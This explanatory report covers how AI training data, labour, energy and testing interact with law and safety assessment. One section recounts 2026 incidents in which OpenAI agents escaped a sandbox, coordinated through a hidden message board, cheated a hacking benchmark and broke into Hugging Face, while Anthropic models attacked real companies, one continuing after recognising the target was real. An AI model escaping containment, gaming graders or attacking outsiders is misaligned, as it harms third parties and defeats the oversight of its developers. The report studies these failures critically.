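Any amount of forced labour can bar a product, even if the finished product contains no trace of it. In principle, a single batch of labels made with forced labour could bar a model. The rule goes further than British copyright law did in Getty's case against Stability AI, where the judge required the model to be a copy of the photographs.

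But a court would first have to accept that a model is a product. The regulation defines a product as an extracted, harvested, produced or manufactured item that can be valued in money and traded. A file of weights that a company sells could fit that definition, but a chatbot that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, so the ban might not cover it.

The definition of forced labour is a greater obstacle. The regulation uses the International Labour Organization's definition, which covers work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. Low pay and disturbing material are not enough to meet it. Nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that Sama prevented its workers from resigning, and the workers objected when the work ended. The case would be different if a labelling company confiscated its workers' passports, or withheld three months' wages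 until they had finished a set of violent videos. Even if the regulation had been in force in 2021, it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's filter.

If it did apply to such a case, the remedy might depend on how the developer had used the labels. If only a replaceable part of a product is tainted, the disposal order covers just that part. A developer who had used the labels only to train a separate filter could replace the filter and keep selling the chatbot. Labels that had shaped the chatbot's own weights would be much harder to replace.

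There is no similar ban on products made with electricity from illegally polluting sources. There is a precedent in environmental law, as the EU has adopted a ban on certain goods linked to deforestation, including coffee, cocoa and rubber. Applying such a ban to electricity would be difficult, because a data centre may train several companies' models at once, and nobody could tell which of them used the power from a particular turbine.

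### Why not leave it to labour and environmental law?

There is a good case for leaving these harms to labour inspectors and environmental regulators, who know how to check payslips and emissions. Their rules also treat companies alike. A turbine near a school is equally harmful whether it powers Grok or a steel mill, so it would be odd for only the AI company to face a second penalty. Most importantly, their remedies help the people harmed. Pollution controls would help the residents of Southaven in a way that withdrawing Grok would not, especially if xAI used the same turbines to train a replacement.

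This view persuades even some people who track AI's harms that a power plant is not their concern. But an automated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists the turbines as an AI incident because xAI's systems depend on them (OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026)). That reasoning is too broad, because AI systems also depend on roads and water pipes. A better reason for people who assess AI to pay attention is that the specialised laws have worked badly here.

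In Southaven, the regulator told xAI it needed no permit, and the company went from no turbines to 69 in about a year. Private groups had to sue, and the federal government tried to stop them. By the time a judge rejected the permit exemption, the first turbines had been running for more than a year. Pallone notes that a future government could still sue, because the Clean Air Act allows five years to bring a case, but that would not reduce the pollution in the meantime. The moderators in Kenya needed more than two years just to establish that they could sue Facebook's owner there.

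The penalties may also be too small. At $124,426 a day, one violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most about $45 million, and Anthropic's rent brings in nearly that much every day. If the court counted each of 69 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $3.1 billion, enough to matter even to SpaceX. A smaller case suggests the usual scale. Mississippi regulators say the company could face fines of $6.1 million over alleged violations of its water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026), which is less than four hours of Anthropic's rent.

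Better enforcement would be the most direct solution. A faster permit decision or a larger fine would help Logsdon's children more than a paragraph in a system card would. But a hospital or government department choosing a model has to decide under the enforcement that exists now. A ruling may be years away, so the lack of one doesn't show that the developer treated its workers and neighbours properly. The buyer can ask who labelled the data, what they earned and where the electricity came from, and buy only if the answers are satisfactory.

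## Break-ins during safety tests: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. For these tests, the companies switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models. The organisations that the models attacked did not know about the tests.

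### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trouble began in May, two months before the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was then training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another in a shared software service. An OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and security staff repaired it. The people leading the repair did not realise that agents had been using the service as a message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

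By 8 July the agents were online again and working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck began searching the internet for solutions, and they attacked Hugging Face because it might be storing them. Most already had the required answer by cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. They had wrongly concluded that the grading program also checked how they had found the answer.

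Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

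Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its site. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models.

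In both versions of how OpenAI found out about the attack, Hugging Face noticed it first. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, a week after that weekend. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

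OpenAI disclosed more on 26 August in a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published an independent investigation the same day. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covers what the company had still not disclosed.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, a model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in total.

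The runs were exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access, and they treated the real computers they reached as part of the exercise.

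Three models were involved. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

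An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and made the break-ins public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

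Other organisations have reported similar incidents. In early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The model had been deliberately given internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

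### An escape and an open connection

Anthropic argues that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The distinction is a fair one to draw between the models, though it makes no difference to the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered. A model that breaks through a barrier is more worrying than one that strays onto the internet after its developer has said it has no connection. But Opus 4.7 carried on after acknowledging that its target was real, which is hard to blame on the connection. The distinction also reflects poorly on Anthropic as a company. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about,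 although OpenAI missed several warnings. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented their incidents by checking whether the test machines were online.

The models were also at different stages of release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, was already publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. One of the three Claude models was also internal. The other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are commercial, but Anthropic does not state whether customers could already use them when the break-ins happened.

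Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, paused part of the training of its latest models and began building stricter sandboxes. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests the model with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI already had such a monitoring system but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

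Anthropic announced on 31 August that it would resume testing. Its changes include real-time monitoring, better-protected test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was also planning an independent review by METR.

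### Why a release decision comes too late

Keeping OpenAI's internal model off the market did not protect Hugging Face, because the model did the damage without being released. A developer also decides whether a hacking test is safe to run before it knows the result. It therefore has to assume that a new model may be better at hacking than the last one and design the sandbox accordingly.

The evidence of these break-ins was in the test records themselves, not in separate documents like Sama's payslips or Anthropic's download logs, and it also helps in judging the models. OpenAI found that one training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made its internal model more likely to use similar methods in the tests. A developer should consider such a finding when deciding whether to release a model or its successor. Even if the finding makes the next model safer for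 users, it does not undo the harm to Hugging Face's servers.

A low risk in each test is also not enough when a developer runs so many. Six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that repeated all the runs should expect six more break-ins, and if the runs were independent, its chance of having none would be only about 0.25 per cent. To keep the chance of any break-in below 1 per cent, it would need to reduce the risk per run to about one in 14 million. These figures are rough, because runs of the same exercise tend to go wrong together, as four of Anthropic's six did.

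### Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This lets a laboratory try out an idea without meeting rules written for products. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and researchers must still obey other EU laws.

In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts the two companies' tests outside the Act. The Act supports this view by defining real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies intended to run a simulation, and nobody intended a model to enter Hugging Face. If an accident could turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, a developer would not know beforehand which rules applied.

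The best argument on the other side is that the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards that customers could not use, and that another model led the attack. But it would be strange if a developer could regain the exclusion for a product by switching off its safeguards.

Another argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a similar view from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could count as a failure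 of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 binds a company as the provider of a model on the market, so it may not cover a research model that the company never sells. On that reading, a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by using it only internally.

The exception for real-world testing might even fit Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet from the start, so the tests took place among real systems, whatever the company believed, while OpenAI's agents started in isolation and broke out. Anthropic could still rely on the definition, since it never planned to test Claude on real companies.

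The case for applying the Act is good for GPT-5.6 Sol and weak for OpenAI's internal model. It is harder to judge for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 without knowing whether they were on sale at the time.

The European Commission has not yet taken a formal position. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after all these break-ins, although the duties it enforces had already applied for a year. On 9 October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. According to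 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. It also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

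If the Act does not apply, the victims would have to rely on other laws. Laws against hacking would be hard to use, because they usually require intent, and no employee of either company told a model to attack a real organisation. Someone whose personal data was in a stolen database might have a stronger claim under data protection law, which requires companies to keep such data secure.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

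American state officials moved faster. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI, accusing it of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI had told the public that it contained such tests and watched them constantly, which Bonta argues was deceptive. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost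 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the other systems attacked include a foreign government's health databases.

The complaint's title cites California's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the newer state laws on internal use and incident reports. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as smoke from a factory. Bonta argues that uncontrolled testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. OpenAI might answer that most people suffered no harm. The figure of 80 helps Bonta show that the danger continues, but it does not by itself show how serious each loss of control was.

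OpenAI's own timeline supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Its staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and the agents caused an outage a week before the attack. The company concedes that some of those signals should have triggered an earlier response.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties. Those profits would be difficult to calculate, because the attack itself earned OpenAI nothing. Any benefit came from testing faster and more cheaply than a careful company would have.

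California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court order about testing could matter more than either sum because it would apply to every later model, though it would not require OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol.

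OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta support his point about other labs. But similar problems elsewhere don't make OpenAI innocent, and Bonta could sue those two companies as well.

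### Outsiders who never agreed to a test

Unlike a patient who joins a drug trial, Hugging Face could not read about the risks and refuse, and no developer could ask everyone who owns a computer for permission. The AI Act requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems, but that rule was not written for a company that a model attacks by accident.

When consent is impractical, the law can impose other duties. A demolition company doesn't ask every passer-by for permission to use explosives, but it has to close off the site. In much of the United States it must also pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, even if it took every precaution. This rule is called strict liability, and it exists because a company that chooses to do something dangerous for its own benefit should pay for the damage it causes to strangers.

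The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Strict liability for hacking tests would have made OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's repairs and forensic work, whether or not the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI did help Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders, but it did so voluntarily.

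Strict liability does not help a victim that does not know what happened, and one of the organisations that Claude entered may have gone more than three months without being told. Developers should therefore also be required to examine their test records promptly and notify anyone their models have harmed. Outsiders should investigate too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers examine which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether particular training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests releasing basic facts sooner.

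Developers can object that such duties would discourage testing and leave users at greater risk. Without knowing how well GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, OpenAI would not know which safeguards the model needed, and criminals could use it against thousands of companies. Requiring the usual safeguards during every test would also be a mistake. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise its test infrastructure, but a test with safeguards in place does not measure what the model can do if someone gets around them.

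This objection is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't justify careless testing. Suppose a year of hacking tests helps a developer prevent 50 attacks by its users but causes three break-ins. Stopping the tests would do more harm than good. But if monitoring would prevent two of the break-ins without reducing the number of attacks prevented, the developer has no good excuse for not monitoring. OpenAI could have monitored its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic could have checked the internet connection, without making the tests any less informative.

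The objection is also weaker for OpenAI's internal model. Testing it could have warned the company about what its future products would be able to do, but the model was never going to reach users, so OpenAI could have delayed the test until it had a working sandbox.

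## Models built only from permitted data: Apertus and the Common Pile

Many AI companies argue that nobody can train a large language model without vast amounts of copyrighted material, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model*. If they are right, a developer that wants a capable model has little choice but to use other people's work without permission. Two groups tested this by training only on permitted data, though they defined permission differently. The Swiss group that built Apertus used public web pages unless the owner had refused. The other group built the Common Pile only from works that are out of copyright or that their owners have licensed for anyone to use. Both groups' models match some models trained on unlicensed text with similar resources, but they fall far short of the leading models of late 2026.

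### How Apertus handled refusals and personal data

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not copy their pages. Developers who respect the file usually check it only when they copy a page, so a newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its 2015 articles in training sets. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied later refusals to earlier copies. They fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text, then deleted whatever those files barred AI crawlers from copying, from copies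 dating back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest.

The team treated a site with no available robots.txt file as usable. An owner who refused in February 2025 was too late to keep their site out of this version, and a writer whose essay appears on someone else's site can't refuse this way because they don't control that site's robots.txt file.

To protect personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. This filter would have left the patient's name and diagnosis in the clinic letter that the imaginary model Heron memorised.

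The team's main protection against memorisation was Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2 per cent of tokens in the training text but does not train the model to predict them. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones are skipped, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. A model that gives each correct token of a 200-token song lyric a probability of 0.99 has a 13 per cent chance of reproducing all of it. If four of those tokens were skipped in training and the model gives each a probability of only 0.2, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.02 per cent.

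To test the method, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some 128 times, and later prompted the models with the openings. The continuations were barely closer to the originals than those for extracts the models had never seen. This is strong evidence that the method works for exact copies, but near-copies are harder. Each copy of Heron's letter had a different date, which would change the gaps in the next 50 tokens, and those tokens probably include the patient's name.

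The team published the weights, intermediate versions, training code and the scripts that recreate the training data. Anyone can use these scripts to check whether a particular website is in Apertus's data.

### Which licences the Common Pile accepts

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted a work only if it was in the public domain or its owner had licensed it for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. They therefore allowed software licences such as MIT and the Creative Commons licences that require users at most to credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms, but excluded licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

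The Common Pile is about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code, Wikipedia and books published before 1929.

Anyone can upload a novel they do not own and attach a free licence to it, which is called licence laundering. The team therefore used only sources where it was confident that the copyright owner had chosen the licence, and rejected several well-known collections. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons markers, then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where the licence covered all the content. It also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over a million of their videos.

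Even a genuine licence may not mean that the author consented to AI training, because many authors chose their licences before they had heard of language models. Many of these licences also require credit, but researchers still cannot reliably trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it.

### Results against models of the same size

Apertus did well against Meta's Llama models on general language tests but poorly in mathematics and coding. The table gives average scores in per cent.

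| Tests | Apertus 8B | Llama 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| Coding and mathematics, after post-training | 44.2 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 74.3 |

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models on their data, both called Comma and each with 7 billion weights. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at coding and academic subjects but worse at everyday common sense. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2.

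These rivals date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, beat both versions of Comma on most tests.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-weight model trained entirely on Common Pile data, which outperformed the other open models of its size in its developers' tests. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an October update that can also interpret images and sound and improves on the first Apertus in nearly every test. But they write that fully open models trail those whose developers publish only the weights, and that the most capable models are proprietary.

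The gap to those leading models is large. The 2025 version of Apertus 70B solved 47 per cent of a set of basic Python exercises, while OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. No result from Apertus or Comma shows that permitted data would be enough to build such a model.

### Restricted data or less computing power?

A fair test of how restricting training data affects performance has to change only the data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained without the sites that had opted out averaged 42.8 per cent on ten general tests, compared with 42.5 per cent for the model trained on everything, so the exclusion caused no measurable loss. Removing another 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference.

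Medicine was an exception. When the researchers added blocked medical sites late in a longer training run, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent.

Developers may lose little by honouring refusals partly because the exclusion is incomplete. Before filtering, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a passage of roughly 50 words or more with a *New York Times* page. Afterwards 0.267 per cent still did, often because other sites had republished the articles. The small loss also depends on treating silence as permission. Xu and colleagues calculated that removing sites known to have refused would discard about 2 per cent of one set of images, while keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would discard about 96 per cent.

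Hernández-Cano and colleagues also measured the effect of dropping post-training data with unsuitable licences. The average of their 13 scores fell from 46.6 to 43.5 per cent. They report a slightly smaller relative fall, apparently because they mistook the scores on one test for the averages. The entire fall came from two scores for the same exam in academic subjects, marked in different ways. The other 11 averaged about 45.5 per cent both before and after.

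Much of Apertus's weakness therefore probably has other causes. Most rivals had been trained with reinforcement learning, which is known to improve mathematics and coding, but the first Apertus had not. Xu and colleagues also found that the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had probably been too low.

The best comparison for openly licensed text comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who trained identical small models on different datasets. The model trained on their openly licensed data scored highest in academic subjects, but one trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, scored highest on most tests. The researchers suggest that open licences are rare among the blogs, tutorials and hobby sites from which a model learns everyday knowledge.

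Comma was also trained with far less computation than Qwen3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it needed about 41 times as much computation as the smaller Comma run.

More computing power alone would not have closed that gap. At about four bytes per token, the whole Common Pile contains roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering, and the longer Comma run already repeated some sources up to 16 times. A developer with more computing power would soon run out of new text and gain less from each repetition. Restricting the data to open licences therefore weakens a small model relatively little but could weaken a large one much more.

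### What permission might cost

A developer that needs more text can ask owners for a licence. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch model trained partly on text that owners licensed specifically to the project, so some owners are willing to grant one. But the project does not publish that text, so outsiders cannot inspect it as they can Apertus's data.

There is little public evidence on what such licences would cost at scale. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for writing the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A university could not afford that, but the largest developers might, since Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at xAI's sites alone. But the estimate is based on the labour of writing, and owners might ask for more or accept less.

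The total depends heavily on the price per token. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to $3,109 per book, or about 2.4 cents per token for a novel of 130,000 tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $360 billion, and at a thousandth of that rate, $360 million. The settlement compensated owners for piracy and was not a market price, and few people would expect as much per token for a web page as for a novel. But the example shows why a developer could reasonably pay for selected books or medical journals but not for the whole web.

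### Wrong labels and borrowed answers

A dataset's licence label can mislead even a developer that wants to use only permitted data. The developers of Agaram, a Tamil language model, found a dataset listed under a licence that allows commercial use, but the dataset was derived from Stanford's Alpaca data, whose licence forbids commercial use (*Agaram 2.5B*, 2026).

People can also mistake a free licence on a model for permission to use its training data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a careful attempt to build a model that assesses medical trials. The developer trained the released model on only the 1,431 of 2,657 articles that had suitable licences. But that training started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba lets anyone use those weights, which does not mean that the owners of the text used to train Qwen3 gave permission.

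Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, raises the same problem. The Apertus team used answers from Llama and Qwen models in post-training and had a Qwen model judge many of those answers. Meta had trained Llama on books from shadow libraries, so Apertus may have benefited indirectly from books its own rules would have excluded. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by language models for this reason, although they used OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, to transcribe the videos.

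Avoiding synthetic data may create a different problem. If models do not write and rank the sample answers, people have to, and a developer could hire them on the terms that Sama's workers had in Nairobi without making the licences on the training text any less valid.

### What Fairly Trained certifies

Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission for their training data. Under its *Licensed Model Certification*, all the data must be licensed by contract for training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Any model that supplied synthetic data must meet the same conditions. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of each model's training data. Fairly Trained does not certify models that rely on fair use.

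Apertus would probably fail, because its developers trained it on answers from Llama and on web pages whose owners had merely not refused permission. Comma comes closer, but the worldwide condition could be a problem because copyright terms differ between countries. For example, a British novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is in the public domain in the United States but protected in Britain until the end of 2030.

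Developers apply in writing, then pay up to $6,000 and go through a new review each year. Between reviews, Fairly Trained expects them to report any change that would disqualify them. This process is much less intrusive than inspecting the training data, but a dishonest developer might get away with leaving out a dataset. A certificate may also cover only one component of a product, so a buyer needs to check what it covers. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator made of three models, each of which may have different training data.

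Fairly Trained certifies consent but not payment or credit. Its *FAQs* argue that owners who can refuse consent can also bargain for payment and credit. This is plausible for a record label, but Fairly Trained accepts the label's consent without asking the musicians. A singer whose old contract gave the label all the rights may have no chance to bargain.

The certificate also does not cover working conditions or energy. Fairwork, a separate organisation, certifies labour conditions in projects such as data labelling and content moderation, and requires access to suppliers and contact with their workers. Its certification typically leaves out computing infrastructure, so a developer could hold both certificates for a model trained with electricity from unpermitted gas turbines.

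## How safety assessments could take account of development

EU law requires developers to document where a model's training data came from and to have a copyright policy, but it keeps these duties separate from the assessment of whether the model is dangerous. The newest American state laws deal almost entirely with danger. A government deciding how far safety assessments should take account of development has four broad options. It could keep the assessments narrow and rely on other laws, require developers to publish facts about development alongside the safety results, make release depend on a separate review of legitimacy, or extend the assessments to cover all of development.

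### Documentation and copyright under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public. Regulators can request the documentation but must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

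The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires a model's provider to document how it obtained and selected the data, what it did to detect unsuitable sources, how much computing power it used, and how much energy the model consumed. A regulator could therefore learn how much electricity xAI used for Grok, but would have to ask separately whether the turbines had permits. The annex does not cover who labelled the data or what they earned.

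Providers of open-source models do not need this documentation unless the model poses systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The European Commission confirms in a notice that these providers still have to publish the training summary.

These duties make it easier to discover a wrong, but meeting them does not prove that a provider built its model lawfully. A provider that published an accurate summary naming a shadow library would have met its duty to publish a summary, but it might still have infringed copyright.

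### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, but Meta is not on the list of signatories.

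The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice allows developers to crawl only content they can lawfully access. They must not get around paywalls, must obey robots.txt files and must avoid websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must also have a contact point for complaints from copyright owners. A developer that downloaded a ready-made collection such as Books3 might argue that the rules on sources did not apply because they concern crawling, but copyright law would still apply.

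The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already covers development. Developers must assess a model's systemic risks throughout its life and continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the chapter's examples include risks to privacy and the environment.

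But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could also leak a patient's letter, and a turbine causes the same pollution whichever model it powers, so probably neither harm would qualify. The chapter mentions reviewing training data, but its example is a search for signs of tampering. It also lists "lawlessness", meaning a model's tendency to disregard legal duties, as a possible source of risk, but it doesn't list lawless conduct by the developer.

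PPC Land quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". A safety assessor who followed that definition would start after the developer had collected most of the data, although the documentation rules do cover that earlier work.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they review that risk before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crime or cyber-attacks,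 or a model escaping control.

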